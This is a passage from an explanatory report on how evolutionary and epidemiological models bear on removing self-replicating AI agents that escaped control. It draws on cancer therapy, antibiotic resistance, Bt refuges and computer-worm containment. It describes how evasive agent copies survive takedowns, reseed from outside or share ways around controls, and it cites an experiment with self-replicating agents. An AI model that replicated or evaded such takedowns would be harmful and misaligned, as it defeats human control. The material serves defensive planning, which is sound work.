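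If one gene copy in 1,000 is resistant, about one insect in 500 carries a single resistant copy, but only one in a million carries two. A high dose kills nearly all the insects with one copy. The rare insects with two survive, but they will almost certainly mate with susceptible insects if the refuge produces plenty of them. Each of their offspring inherits one resistant copy, so the high dose kills nearly all the offspring that feed on the Bt crop. Without the refuge, the resistant survivors would mate mainly with one another and pass on full resistance.

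Campagne, Smouse and colleagues (2016), in *Impact of violated high-dose refuge assumptions on evolution of Bt resistance*, calculated how quickly small departures from these conditions undermine the strategy. They started with one resistant gene copy in 10,000 and a refuge on 20% of the land, and counted the generations until one copy in ten was resistant. This took about 2,500 generations in the ideal case, but only about 30 when insects with one resistant copy had 2.5% of the survival advantage of those with two and resistant insects were 2.5% more likely than chance to mate with each other.

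The collapse is steep because resistant genes are rare at first. In the ideal case they spread only through insects with two copies, which initially are almost absent. If ε is the combined size of the two departures and q is the share of gene copies that are resistant, the departures speed up the spread of resistance by a factor of about 1 + ε/q. With ε at 0.05 and q at 0.0001, resistance initially spreads about 500 times as fast.

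Larger refuges can make up for some of this. Campagne and colleagues calculated how much land they would need under different assumptions:

| Assumptions | Aim | Refuge needed |
|---|---|---|
| Fully recessive resistance, random mating | At least 40 generations of control | Usually under 5% of the land |
| One resistant copy gives 5% of the advantage, random mating | At least 40 generations of control | Over 25% |
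| One resistant copy gives 5% of the advantage, and mating departs from random by 5% | At least 40 generations of control, with a moderate cost of resistance | Over 40% |
| Small departures and a typical cost of resistance | No increase in resistance at all | Over 30% in most cases |

The second row matters in practice because US regulators defined a high dose as one likely to kill about 95% of insects with one copy of the resistance gene. By these calculations, that dose is too weak for a 5% refuge. Surveys may not reveal the problem in time, since many could detect non-random mating only when it exceeded 10%.

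Even a refuge of the right size may produce too few susceptible insects. Hackett and Bonsall (2016), in *Type of fitness cost influences the rate of evolution of resistance*, cite earlier models in which competition within a crowded refuge leaves fewer insects to mate. In their own model, fitness costs slowed the evolution of resistance more when they reduced the number of offspring than when they made insects weaker competitors, because competitiveness matters only when insects are crowded. They conclude that a high dose and a refuge will not preserve susceptibility in the long term unless something else also limits resistance.

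### Containment

Bacteria and tumour cells mostly reproduce without mating, so susceptible cells cannot dilute resistance in the next generation, but they can slow the growth of resistant cells by competing with them. Containment uses this competition by giving just enough treatment to keep the whole population at a tolerable size. In 2009, Gatenby and colleagues proposed adaptive therapy, a version of containment for cancer.

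*How to Use a Chemotherapeutic Agent* (Hansen, Woods and Read, 2017) compares how long containment and aggressive treatment can delay the failure of a drug that is bound to fail eventually. Susceptible cells suppress resistant ones, but they also produce new resistant cells by mutation. The benefit of suppression grows with the number of resistant cells, while the supply of new mutants does not. Above a certain number of resistant cells, which the paper calls the balance threshold, susceptible cells therefore do more good than harm.

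If resistance does not reduce a cell's fitness, the threshold is u(K − M), where u is the chance that a new cell is resistant, K is the population size at which growth stops, and M is the largest tolerable size. For agents, if there is room for 100,000 copies, defenders can tolerate 10,000, and one new copy in 10,000 is evasive, the threshold is nine evasive copies. With more than nine, the ordinary copies slow the growth of the evasive ones more than they add to it. With fewer, defenders would do better, for the time being, to remove every ordinary copy they could.

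The better strategy over the whole course of treatment depends on this threshold. If the patient already has more resistant cells than the threshold when the tumour or infection reaches a tolerable size, containment delays failure longer than aggressive treatment does, in some cases more than doubling the time. If the patient has fewer, containment speeds up resistance at first and slows it later, so either strategy may be better. If the largest tolerable population is itself below the threshold, aggressive treatment is always better.

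A fitness disadvantage in resistant cells does not always favour containment. If resistant cells reproduce more slowly, competition has less growth to suppress, so the threshold rises. The threshold falls if the disadvantage is instead a greater sensitivity to crowding.

The model accounts for the harm done by the tolerated population only through the choice of M. A patient may live fairly well with a small tumour, but if any running copy of an agent could do serious damage, M would have to be close to zero, and containment would lose its advantage.

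### A second strike on a small population

The other way to use a second treatment is to wait until the first has made the population small. In cancer treatment, this is called two-strike therapy or extinction therapy, and it means changing drugs while few cells are left. Doctors usually change drugs only when a tumour has visibly started to grow again. By then it may contain millions of cells, some of them resistant to the next drug as well.

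The timing of a second removal method matters. Suppose one copy in 10,000 can evade it. If defenders use it at the bottom of the U-shaped curve, when 65 agents remain, the chance that at least one can evade it is about 0.65%. If they wait until the population has grown back to 10,000, the chance is about 63%.

Patil, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing evolutionary rescue in cancer using two-strike therapy*, used rescue theory to find the best time to switch drugs. Their standard model tumour had a million cells sensitive to both drugs, 100 resistant to each drug alone, and none resistant to both. The best time to switch was close to when the tumour was smallest. Switching a little late was usually better than switching too early, because an early switch stopped the first drug while it was still killing cells that could survive the second.

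Earlier work by Gatenby and colleagues had recommended striking sooner, while the tumour was still shrinking. Patil and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the earlier model's assumption that very small populations could not sustain themselves, so a little more treatment was enough to eliminate them. The assumption could hold for agents that depend on a few powerful hosts to run their model, but an agent that carries its own weights might recover from a single copy on a suitable machine.

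Dabi and colleagues found that success depended less on the tumour's exact size than on whether it still contained cells resistant to the second drug. When the switch to that drug came at the best time, the tumour disappeared in 99% of simulations if no resistant cells were left, in 6% if they made up 0.1% of the tumour, and in none if they made up more. They caution that real tumours are larger than the simulated ones and may contain a smaller share of resistant cells, which could make success more likely.

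The two studies differ on which drug to use first. In one comparison by Dabi and colleagues, a weaker first drug reduced the best extinction rate from 81% to 61%, while a weaker second drug made almost no difference. Patil and colleagues also got their highest extinction rates with two strong drugs. When resistance reduced cells' fitness, however, a weaker first drug let doctors switch successfully at a wider range of tumour sizes before the low point, because the slower decline gave cells resistant to the second drug more time to die out. Dabi and colleagues' model did not include this loss of fitness, which may explain the difference.

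Two strikes can eliminate larger populations than one, but only up to a limit. With their standard settings and no competition between cells, Patil and colleagues calculated that two strikes had a 95% chance of success only if the tumour had no more than about 7 million cells. The limit for a single treatment was a thousand to ten thousand times lower. Above 100 million cells, two strikes never had more than a 40% chance of success. They consider long-term control a possible alternative when resistant cells are common and grow well.

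The main practical difficulty is timing the second strike, because a tumour near its smallest size is probably too small to detect. Some delay seems tolerable. In simulations by Dabi and colleagues, the chance of success was above 90% if the second strike came when the tumour had grown 10% from its smallest size, and still about 80% when it had grown 150%. Even after 150% growth, the tumour may not be visible on a scan.

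## Mathematical models of how fast and how completely a takedown must work

The evolutionary rescue calculations assumed that a takedown was already shrinking the ordinary population. This requires the reproduction number R to be below 1, meaning that each copy makes fewer than one new copy on average before defenders remove it. The population then eventually dies out if no new copies arrive from outside.

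### The share of copying attempts to block

Defenders can lower R by blocking attempts to copy, for example by patching the machines that agents would otherwise enter. If they block a share c of the attempts at random, each copy produces R(1 − c) new ones instead of R, which is below 1 when c exceeds 1 − 1/R. Epidemiologists use the same formula to calculate what share of people to vaccinate, as Vegvari, Abbott and colleagues (2021) explain in *Commentary on the use of the reproduction number R*. At R = 2, defenders must block more than 50% of attempts, and at R = 10, more than 90%.

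A single sweep that removes 90% of the running copies does not change how many new copies each survivor makes. The population returns to its old size after one generation at R = 10, and after three or four at R = 2.

Holding R just below 1 is also risky. With R at 0.9, a population of 10,000 copies takes 88 generations to fall to an expected size below one and makes about 90,000 new copies on the way, nine times as many as in the slow takedown of the rescue example, where R was 0.5.

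An average R can hide places where agents are still spreading. Suppose R is 2 and defenders protect 60% of the vulnerable machines. If agents pick targets evenly across the network, R falls to 0.8. But if the unprotected machines all belong to a few companies that refuse to cooperate, and agents mostly attack machines near the ones they run on, R inside those companies stays close to 2. Vegvari and colleagues recommend treating an outbreak near elimination as a set of separate local outbreaks. They also warn that when a disease spreads mainly between neighbours, standard methods can estimate R as close to 1 even though transmission would have to fall a long way to stop the outbreak.

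Sellke, Shroff and Bagchi (2005), in *Modeling and Automated Containment of Worms*, applied the threshold to computer worms. In their model, a worm is certain to die out if and only if each infected machine infects, on average, no more than one other. Their main example was Code Red, which infected about 360,000 web servers in 2001 by trying internet addresses at random. About one address in 11,930 belonged to a vulnerable machine, so limiting each infected machine to 11,930 addresses would have ended the outbreak eventually, however fast the worm scanned. With a limit of 10,000, R would have been about 0.84, and Sellke and colleagues calculated a 99% chance that the worm would infect fewer than 360 machines.

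The limit can be high enough for ordinary use because nearly all of Code Red's attempts failed. To contain AI agents that choose their targets, it would have to be much lower, about 11 attempts for the first-generation copies in the Palisade experiment. Ordinary computers routinely contact more machines than that.

### How quickly defenders must react

The longer a copy runs, the more copies it makes, so R also depends on how soon defenders act. *Internet Quarantine* (Moore, Shannon and colleagues, 2003) estimated how soon they must act by simulating a worm like Code Red, with each infected machine trying ten addresses a second. The paper counted a defence as completely effective if, in 95% of simulated outbreaks, the worm reached no more than 1% of vulnerable machines within a day.

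Address blacklisting blocks all traffic from machines known to be infected, so defenders have to find each infected machine separately. Content filtering blocks any traffic containing a pattern typical of the worm, so defenders who identify the pattern once can block every copy. In a comparison of the two, blacklisting was completely effective only if defenders reacted in under 20 minutes, while content filtering allowed them nearly two hours.

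The 20-minute limit is the point where R equals 1. At ten addresses a second, an infected machine needs about 20 minutes to try 11,930 addresses and find one vulnerable machine. If defenders blacklist it sooner, it infects fewer than one other machine on average. With content filtering, the worm spreads freely until the filter is in place and then stops, so the time limit depends instead on how much early spread defenders can accept.

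For AI agents, closing accounts or wiping servers one at a time resembles blacklisting, while cutting off a service that every copy uses resembles content filtering. Filtering has an advantage only if the copies have something in common. Moore and colleagues note that if every copy needed its own pattern, filtering would work no better than blacklisting. The agents in the Palisade experiment already improvised their installations, though they still had the same model weights.

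Faster worms left defenders much less time. If a worm probed 100 addresses a second, defenders had to start blacklisting within 3 minutes, or filtering within 18 minutes, to keep infections to 10% of vulnerable machines. At 1,000 addresses a second, filtering had to start within about 2 minutes.

### How much of the network must take part

Those reaction times are for a defence in which every machine on the internet takes part. Moore and colleagues then placed about 339,000 vulnerable machines on a map of the 2001 internet and let only some networks filter traffic, with a reaction time of two hours. When 75% of customer networks took part, the Code Red-like worm still infected more than 25% of vulnerable machines within a day. When the 20 best-connected internet providers filtered traffic instead, it infected only a minority of machines, and with the top 40 it infected less than 5%. Large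 providers were effective because they carry other networks' traffic. The top ten alone could block almost 90% of the paths between vulnerable machines.

Against a worm ten times as fast, even the 100 best-connected providers, which covered 99.7% of the routes between networks, could not hold infections below 18%, however quickly they reacted. The threshold formula helps explain why. A machine that scans 100 addresses a second and stays infected for a day can find about 720 vulnerable machines. To bring R down to 1 over that day alone, defenders would have to block about 99.86% of its infection attempts.

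Greater speed can therefore partly make up for lower coverage, and greater coverage for lower speed. If a copy makes new copies at a steady rate, R is that rate multiplied by the copy's average life. The table compares the agents from the rescue example, which make one new copy every ten days, with agents that make one every three hours. The faster rate is close to the estimate for Qwen3.6-27B in the Palisade experiment, allowing for its failures. The figures assume the agents do not run out of suitable machines.

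| Average life of a copy | R at one new copy every ten days | Share to block | R at one new copy every three hours | Share to block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.1 | None | 8 | 87.5% |
| 20 days | 2 | 50% | 160 | 99.4% |
| 100 days | 10 | 90% | 800 | 99.9% |

### Worms that double in seconds and agents that may take days

The Slammer worm of January 2003 spread too fast for people to contain. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports that the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds in the first minute, and that the worm infected over 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. Code Red had taken about 37 minutes to double. Many sites began blocking Slammer's traffic within an hour, but the worm had infected almost every vulnerable machine long before any of them acted.

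*Very Fast Containment of Scanning Worms* (Weaver, Staniford and Paxson, 2004) describes algorithms for network hardware that could automatically stop a machine after fewer than ten scans for new targets. An agent that already has a specific target might not scan at all.

AI agents may give defenders more time to respond. If a replicator on household devices doubled every two days, in line with Zhou and Freeman's expectation, defenders who took a week to act would face about 11 times as many copies as at the start. A week's delay would be serious, but it would leave time to contact hosting companies and get court orders. If agents doubled every three hours, a week would be long enough for 56 doublings, but they would run out of machines well before then.

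The week begins only when someone notices the agents. Slammer was hard to miss because it overloaded networks and put cash machines out of service. Moore, Paxson and colleagues warned that if it had stopped spreading after ten minutes, identifying the attack would probably have taken hours or days, and defenders might never have found many of the infected machines. A slow agent may cause no visible disruption while it spreads. If the number of copies doubles every two days, a single copy becomes about 1,000 in 20 days.

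### Whether a few survivors can be left to die out

In the models so far, each copy spreads independently, so even one survivor can restart the population if its R is above 1. Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, consider agents that work together to break into machines. If a larger group is more likely to succeed, the population may have a critical size below which it dies out. Ecologists call this a strong Allee effect.

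In each interval of the model, the population loses a fraction μ of its agents and makes one joint attempt to add more. A successful attempt adds κ new agents for each existing one, so the population grows only if the chance of success is greater than μ/κ. When agents work alone, the chance of success is the same at any population size, so there is no critical size. When they cooperate, each doubling of the population reduces the chance of failure by a fixed proportion.

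In the paper's main example, a group of agents needs a 20% chance of success to grow. A group of 16 has a 10% chance, and each doubling in size reduces the chance of failure by about 2.4%, so the critical size is about 463. A takedown that reduced 1,000 such agents to 400 would be enough, because the remaining agents would decline through ordinary losses.

Planning a takedown around such a number would be dangerous. If each doubling reduced the chance of failure by 4.7% instead, the critical size would be about 86. Selection could also lower the critical size, because a partial takedown may leave mostly evasive agents, while Crawley and Tanaka keep the mix of agents fixed. If the survivors were lost at half the previous rate, growth would require only a 10% chance of success, and any group larger than 16 could expand. Agents that can already spread alone have no critical size. Crawley and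 Tanaka call their model a toy theory and do not know whether any real population is near such a threshold.

### When new copies keep arriving

A population can also persist with R below 1 if reseeding continues. Cadotte (2026), in *Evolutionary AI Control*, analyses this with a simple equation for copies made outside a developer's authorised system. If each unauthorised copy leaves b successors on average and F more arrive from the source in each generation, then

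next generation = b × current generation + F

When b is below 1 and F is constant, the population settles at F/(1 − b). With b = 0.5 and F = 10 arrivals per generation, that is 10/(1 − 0.5) = 20. A population of 1,000 would fall to 510, then 265, and after ten generations to about 21, but it would never die out. If the source grew by 10% per generation, the unauthorised population would eventually grow by 10% too, even though each copy left only half a successor on average.

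None of those 20 copies is an evasive variant, though defenders could easily mistake them for evasive survivors. In each generation, ten have just arrived from the source and ten are offspring of the previous generation. Even a removal method that eliminated every copy before it left a successor would leave ten in each generation until someone closed the source.

If defenders cannot close the source completely, they have to decide where to put their effort. *Controlling emerging zoonoses at the animal-human interface* (2020) offers a framework for the same choice with diseases that people catch from animals but rarely pass on. It compares the options for different levels of transmission between people and different risk groups. In Cadotte's equation, the better choice depends on b. At b = 0.5, halving the arrivals reduces the settled population from 20 to 10, while halving b reduces it only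 to about 13. At b = 0.9, halving the arrivals reduces it from 100 to 50, while halving b reduces it to about 18.

Malaria provides real data on this problem. *A sticky situation* (2013) analyzes 30 countries that had eliminated the disease or were trying to. These countries recorded 249,250 imported cases and 4,993 local ones, and the estimated R averaged only about 0.04. Yet *How absolute is zero?* (2010) calculates that even at an R of 0.25, each imported case has more than a 20% chance of causing at least one local case. It concludes that no country can realistically expect zero local transmission while imports continue.

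### Why alternating two methods can fail

Cadotte also shows that two methods that each work alone can fail when defenders alternate them. Suppose agents come in two types, A and B. An anti-B method removes every B before it can copy itself, but each A leaves two copies of type B. An anti-A method removes every A before it can copy itself, but each B leaves two copies of type A. Under either method, the parents are gone by the next generation.

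If defenders start with 100 agents of type A and keep using the anti-B method, the agents leave 200 Bs, and the method then removes all of them. If defenders switch to the anti-A method after one generation, those 200 Bs escape and leave 400 As. Another switch lets the As escape in turn:

| Generation | Anti-B method throughout | Alternating, starting with anti-B |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 A | 100 A |
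| 1 | 200 B | 200 B |
| 2 | 0 | 400 A |
| 3 | 0 | 800 B |
| 4 | 0 | 1,600 A |

Each switch comes just before the current method would have removed the whole population. The result also holds when removal is imperfect. In another version, each type leaves a few copies of both types under either method. Either method used alone eventually shrinks the population by about 45% per generation, but alternating them every generation still slightly more than doubles it.

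Defenders can avoid this failure by switching less often. Cadotte proves that in the second version, keeping each method in place for at least two generations makes the population decline in the long run, though it may grow briefly after a switch. Two generations would take days or weeks for slow agents and hours for fast ones. Defenders could also use both methods at once, but the example does not model this.

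The growth depends on an unusual inheritance pattern in which most new copies are of the type that the current method removes. No one has observed this in AI agents, and an agent that adapted well to a takedown would mostly produce copies that the method does not remove. Both the reseeding and the alternating results are theoretical, with no supporting field data. Cadotte notes that applying such tests to a real deployment would require evidence of how its agents reproduce and how reliably the controls work.

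## Laboratory experiments and clinical trials on dose, combination and timing

In the models, the choice between hard and gentle treatment depended on conditions that are difficult to observe in a real outbreak, above all the number of resistant individuals already present. Laboratory researchers can set these conditions. They can put a known number of resistant parasites into a mouse, or raise a drug dose at three different speeds, and count what survives. Researchers have much less control in clinical trials, few of which are designed to measure resistance.

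### Size, variety and newcomers

In 2009 Graham Bell and Andrew Gonzalez, biologists at McGill University, exposed hundreds of yeast populations to a salt concentration that normally kills yeast. A few cells in these populations could tolerate it. Bell's 2017 review, *Evolutionary Rescue*, reports that larger populations recovered more often. To recover, a population had to be large enough to contain resistant cells and withstand some chance losses. Populations that met this requirement could recover within 25 generations.

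In *Evolutionary rescue in populations of Pseudomonas fluorescens across an antibiotic gradient* (2013), Ramsayer and colleagues gave bacteria a lethal dose of the antibiotic streptomycin. Populations mixed from several strains evolved resistance more often than populations grown from one, so variety helped as well as size. But populations that start uniform can still adapt. In a 2010 experiment by Samani and Bell, every yeast population began as identical cells, and the larger ones adapted better because they produced more mutations, including some with larger effects. By analogy, defenders facing 100,000 identical agents could not assume that the agents would stay identical.

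A high mutation rate can also save a population. In an experiment described in Bell's review, an ordinary strain of the gut bacterium *E. coli* always died at antibiotic concentrations that two fast-mutating strains could survive. Such strains can mutate up to a thousand times as often as normal ones. The nearest equivalent in software is an agent that rewrites its own code, as the Toronto worm did after failed attacks.

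In 2008 Perron and colleagues exposed bacteria to the antibiotic rifampicin and supplied some populations with immigrants from a source that had never been exposed to the drug. Populations without immigrants often died out, while those that received many always survived. Immigrants add to a population's numbers and bring in new variants. A refuge for Bt crops instead slows the evolution of resistance, but only because insects mate. Agents do not mate, so an untreated group that could still send copies into a cleaned network would resemble Perron's source population more than a farmer's refuge.

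### Gradual and sudden change

Lindsey, Gallie and colleagues (2013) exposed populations of *E. coli* to the antibiotic rifampicin, raising the concentration suddenly in 801 populations, at a moderate rate in 270 and gradually in 184. Very few populations survived the sudden increase and most survived the gradual one. The proportion that survived the moderate increase was in between.

Part of the explanation is that more bacteria stay alive when the dose rises slowly, so more mutants can appear. *Mutant champions save imperiled species from almost certain extinction* (University of Washington, 2013) describes another part, found in the survivors' genes. Bacteria that survived the slower increases carried several mutations. When the researchers tested these one at a time, some protected bacteria only at low doses, but they allowed the bacteria to gain further mutations that protected them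 at high doses. Bacteria exposed to the full dose at once could not build up resistance in these two steps, and the few survivors relied on single mutations.

A takedown that starts mild could open a similar path. Suppose an agent needs two changes to evade a full-strength takedown, and each occurs independently in one new copy in 1,000. If defenders start at full strength and remove copies with only one change before they reproduce, a new copy must get both changes at once, which happens one time in a million. With 10,000 more copies made during the decline, the chance that at least one has both is about 1%. If defenders instead start with a milder takedown that one of the changes is enough to evade, about ten of the 10,000 new copies will have that change. Once those ten have together made 1,000 copies, the chance that at least one has both changes is about 63%.

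Benjamin Kerr, who led the bacterial study, applied the same reasoning to antibiotics in industrial and farm waste, where low concentrations may prepare bacteria to resist high doses. Scattered account closures in the months before a coordinated takedown might similarly prepare agents to resist it.

*Adaptive Laboratory Evolution of Antibiotic Resistance Using Different Selection Regimes* reports that lines of bacteria died out when the drug concentration rose quickly, in steps of 50% or 100%. The study treats this as a practical problem because laboratories that breed resistant bacteria usually want to keep their lines alive.

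If a campaign waits too long between neighbouring networks, the pressure on agents may increase gradually from one network to the next instead of over time. In *Range adaptation and eco-evolutionary rescue in a deteriorating environment*, Gonzalez and Bell (2011) grew yeast in 60-well plates, with little salt at one side and a lot at the other. They combined three rates of change (none, slow and fast) with three patterns of movement between wells and used four plates for each combination, for a total of 2,160 populations. The yeast adapted best when conditions worsened slowly and some cells could move. Moving only 5% of each population per growth cycle roughly doubled the number of populations rescued at the edge of the range. If defenders cleaned strictly run networks thoroughly but loosely run ones only lightly, agents could adapt in the loosely run networks before moving into the strictly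 run ones.

Mild pressure can make a population more or less likely to survive severe pressure later. Gonzalez and Bell (2013), in *Evolutionary rescue and adaptation to abrupt environmental change*, kept two species of yeast at various sublethal salt levels for about 100 generations, then moved them to a lethal one. Baker's yeast survived more often if it had lived in saltier conditions, while its wild relative *Saccharomyces paradoxus* survived less often. Bell tentatively attributes the difference to baker's yeast tolerating salt much better from the start. Nobody knows which species an AI agent would resemble, so the case against a gradual takedown relies more on the bacterial results than on the yeast results.

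### Aggressive treatment in mice with malaria

In most of these experiments, researchers recorded whether a population survived a stress that killed its ancestors. Competitive release is harder to study this way because it requires resistant and susceptible individuals to share a host. Huijben, Bell and colleagues (2013), in *Aggressive Chemotherapy and the Selection of Drug Resistant Pathogens*, created that situation in mice with malaria.

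In their first experiment, each mouse received about ten parasites resistant to the drug pyrimethamine and a million susceptible ones. In the second, the researchers injected about 25 resistant parasites when the susceptible population peaked, so only about one parasite in 100 million was resistant, close to what a single new mutation would produce. On the sixth day of infection, they began one of three treatments or left the mice untreated. Light treatment was a single dose of 4 mg/kg of body weight, and moderate treatment was a single dose of 8 mg/kg. Aggressive treatment was 8 mg/kg a day for five days in the first experiment and seven in the second, or 10 and 14 times the total light dose.

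Without treatment, the resistant parasites barely grew. Mice that received more of the drug later carried more resistant parasites and could pass them on for longer. The estimated probability that resistant parasites would infect a mosquito was negligible after light treatment and 162 times as high after aggressive treatment. Aggressively treated mice were also the most infectious overall, counting both kinds of parasite.

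Untreated mice had the worst health, but mice given aggressive treatment were no healthier than those given lighter treatments. In the first experiment, aggressive treatment led to more weight loss and anaemia early on, possibly because the drug was toxic, and then to a second bout of anaemia as the resistant parasites multiplied.

The groups were small, with only five mice in the first experiment's aggressive group. After exclusions for deaths and failed infections, the analysis covered 61 of 72 mice. Huijben and colleagues also calculated infectiousness from the density of parasites in the blood, without letting mosquitoes bite. An earlier experiment from the same laboratory did let them bite. Bell, Huijben and colleagues (2012), in *Enhanced Transmission of Drug-Resistant Parasites to Mosquitoes following Drug Treatment*, found that susceptible parasites could completely prevent initially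 rare resistant ones from reaching mosquitoes until treatment removed the susceptible ones.

In the pyrimethamine experiments, the drug could not control the resistant parasites at all. *Rapid Response to Selection, Competitive Release and Increased Transmission Potential* reports a repeat of the test with artesunate, using resistant parasites that the drug still cleared from the blood, but more slowly. These parasites also reached their highest densities in the most strongly treated mice. A somewhat evasive agent could therefore benefit from a takedown that removes some of its own copies, provided that the takedown removes far more of the ordinary ones.

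These results count against one common argument for aggressive treatment, that it leaves no chance of resistance. They are weaker evidence about the risk of new mutants. Huijben and colleagues gave every mouse resistant parasites, so aggressive treatment had little opportunity to prevent resistance from arising. As in Day and Read's model, their criticism applies only when toxicity or cost rules out a dose strong enough to kill the resistant parasites too. Because they tested only one drug in one animal model, they make no recommendation for patients. For defenders, light treatment would carry the same risk as containment, because it leaves ordinary copies running.

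### Several drugs at once

Doctors can also hinder resistance by giving several drugs together. Uecker, Osmond and colleagues, in *Modeling evolutionary rescue*, trace this idea to Paul Ehrlich, who had also advised doctors to hit hard. They list HIV, tuberculosis and malaria as diseases in which it has worked. For tuberculosis, their earliest source is a 1950 report by Britain's Medical Research Council on streptomycin given with a second drug. But they say it is unclear whether a combination is always better than a single drug, and which way of giving several drugs is best.

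The broadest test of that question for bacteria is a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many trials. In *The effect of combining antibiotics on resistance*, Siedentop, Kachalov and colleagues (2024) found 42 trials that assigned patients, at random or nearly so, to more or fewer antibiotics and tested their bacteria before and after. No patient in either group acquired resistance in 13 of these trials, which left 29 trials with 5,054 patients for the analysis.

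The result is an odds ratio, which is the odds of acquiring resistance in the group given more antibiotics divided by the odds in the group given fewer. A value below 1 therefore favours more antibiotics. The 95% confidence interval is the range of values that fit the data reasonably well.

| Trials included | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All 29 trials | 1.23 | 0.68 to 2.25 |
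| *Helicobacter pylori*, a stomach bacterium | 0.14 | 0.03 to 0.55 |
| *Mycobacterium avium* complex, relatives of the tuberculosis bacterium | 0.18 | 0.06 to 0.52 |
| *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, a common cause of hospital infections | 3.42 | 1.03 to 11.43 |
| The two groups had no antibiotic in common | 4.73 | 2.14 to 10.42 |
| The two groups had at least one antibiotic in common | 0.55 | 0.28 to 1.07 |
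| Counting only resistance to the antibiotics both groups took | 0.39 | 0.18 to 0.81 |

If 20% of patients on fewer antibiotics acquired resistance, an odds ratio of 1.23 would mean that about 24% of those on more antibiotics did, with a confidence interval from about 15% to 36%. The overall result is therefore compatible with a useful benefit or a serious harm. For *H. pylori*, the rate would fall from 20% on fewer antibiotics to about 3% on more.

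The comparisons in the lower half of the table explain some of the confusion. If one group takes drug A and the other takes B and C, the trial compares different drugs as much as different numbers of drugs. A may be stronger, or resistance to B may already be common. A trial of A against A plus B is closer to testing what a defender wants to know, which is whether a second method protects the first. Those trials tended to favour combinations. When Siedentop and colleagues counted only resistance to the shared drugs, the benefit was unlikely to be due to chance, although results still varied widely between trials.

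The underlying trials were weak for this purpose. Half dated from 1995 or earlier, only nine explicitly defined resistance as an outcome, and most were too small to detect even a large difference. Siedentop and colleagues judged only two of the 42 to have a low risk of bias. They looked at many subgroups, so some differences are more likely to have arisen by chance. The interval for *Pseudomonas* barely excludes no effect.

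The meta-analysis found no general benefit from combinations, but this does not contradict their record in tuberculosis, perhaps their best-known success. Most tuberculosis trials were excluded because doctors often change the drugs during treatment. Two trials qualified, but no patient in either acquired resistance, so they contributed nothing to the average.

Patients on more antibiotics were also more likely to have their treatment changed because of side effects (odds ratio 1.61). Adding a second removal method could similarly disrupt more legitimate users.

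### Why combinations work better against some diseases

HIV needs several separate mutations to resist a combination of drugs, so multiplying the small probabilities of each works well for estimating the chance of resistance. That calculation assumes the probabilities are independent, which is often untrue for bacteria, in part because of cross-resistance, as Siedentop and colleagues explain. Bacteria can also take in resistance genes from one another, so a lineage need not produce every mutation itself. Similarly, a password found by one copy of the Toronto worm became available to all the others. If agents could share ways around a takedown just as easily, combining two takedown methods would protect defenders less than multiplying the odds of evading each would suggest.

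Resistant bacteria can also arrive from outside. Siedentop and colleagues' main measure included these, because it counted any resistant bacterium that was absent before treatment. Their stricter measure counted only bacteria that were susceptible at the start and resistant later. With that measure, the odds ratio fell from 1.23 to 0.74, but the interval (0.34 to 1.59) was again too wide to show whether combinations increased or reduced resistance. Agents reseeded from outside after a takedown could similarly make a combination look like a failure.

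Some drug combinations include only one drug that works against the target bacteria. *Monotherapy versus combination therapy for multidrug-resistant Gram-negative infections* reviewed treatments for bacteria that already resist several drugs. Its case-control studies, which compared past patients, found no difference in deaths between those who had received one drug and those who had received several. In all of these studies, either only one of the combined drugs worked against the bacteria in laboratory tests or it was unclear whether more than one did. Inactive drugs cannot fully explain the lack of benefit, however, because two randomised trials, with 150 patients on combinations and 110 on single drugs, also found no benefit from combinations in which at least two drugs were active.

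Methods that strengthen each other also call for caution. Huijben and colleagues cite laboratory work in which pairs of antibiotics with a greater joint effect than expected sped up the evolution of resistance in bacteria. Such a pair acts like a more aggressive treatment and causes the same competitive release, so how fast a combination kills is a poor guide to how well it prevents resistance.

### Refuges and released males in moth cages

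Another combination pairs a method that kills pests with one that changes what the survivors' offspring inherit. Zhou, Alphey and colleagues tried this with the diamondback moth, a pest of cabbages and related crops, in *Combining the high‐dose/refuge strategy and self‐limiting transgenic insects in resistance management* (2018). They fed most of the caged larvae a diet containing a Bt toxin and kept the rest on toxin-free food as a refuge. They released males with a "self-limiting" gene into some of the cages. The gene kills a male's daughters, but his sons survive and pass on his other genes, including those that make moths susceptible to the toxin.

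The first experiment lasted one generation, and 15% of the relevant gene copies were resistant at the start. The researchers released two engineered males for every wild one. The releases reduced the share of resistant moths in the next generation when the refuge was 10%. With a 20% refuge, resistance was already lower, and the releases made no detectable difference.

A 12-week experiment used the smaller refuge and released about six engineered males per wild male into four of eight cages. The releases reduced both the number of moths and the share that were resistant. In a repeat that began with only 4% of gene copies resistant, no moths in the release cages survived on the toxin diet by the second generation, but the share of resistant gene copies was not significantly lower there than in the other cages. Some cages had shrunk to a handful of insects, and chance can outweigh selection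 in such small groups. A severe takedown would create a similar problem, because the make-up of five or ten surviving agents would be weak evidence of which traits had helped them.

Earlier calculations suggested that releasing one engineered male per wild male would be enough to slow resistance under roughly similar conditions, but the experiment required five or six. The engineered males won fewer mates than wild ones, and fewer of the eggs they fathered hatched. Some of the researchers worked for Oxitec, the company that developed the moths, but they reported these shortcomings in detail.

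Zhou and colleagues name crops with two toxins as another way to make refuges more dependable, citing 2003 work by Zhao and colleagues. That approach could be easier to apply to agents than releasing males, which only works in a species that mates.

### Starting early and stopping early

Huijben and colleagues cite clinical trials in which shorter courses of antibiotics worked as well as longer ones. Where that is true, the extra days of treatment cure no more patients and expose any remaining bacteria to more selection. This counts against the usual advice to finish a course, which rests on the idea that dead bacteria cannot evolve.

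Evidence from ordinary medical practice supports the same conclusion. Costelloe and colleagues' 2010 survey of 24 studies, cited in Bell's review, found that patients who had taken more or longer courses of antibiotics in the previous 12 months were more likely to carry resistant bacteria. This may be partly because doctors prescribe longer courses for more stubborn infections. Resistance was most common within a month of treatment and then declined, though it could last a year. The decline would be expected if resistant bacteria compete less well without the drug.

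When treatment starts may matter more than how long it lasts. Bell points out that resistance to antibiotics is nearly universal while resistance to vaccines is rare, and attributes the difference mainly to population size. A vaccinated person's immune system attacks pathogens while there are very few of them, whereas doctors usually prescribe antibiotics after symptoms appear, when the bacteria are already numerous. The comparison is loose, since vaccines and antibiotics also work in different ways, but it fits the yeast experiments, in which small populations were the least likely to recover.

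### Pausing treatment in prostate cancer

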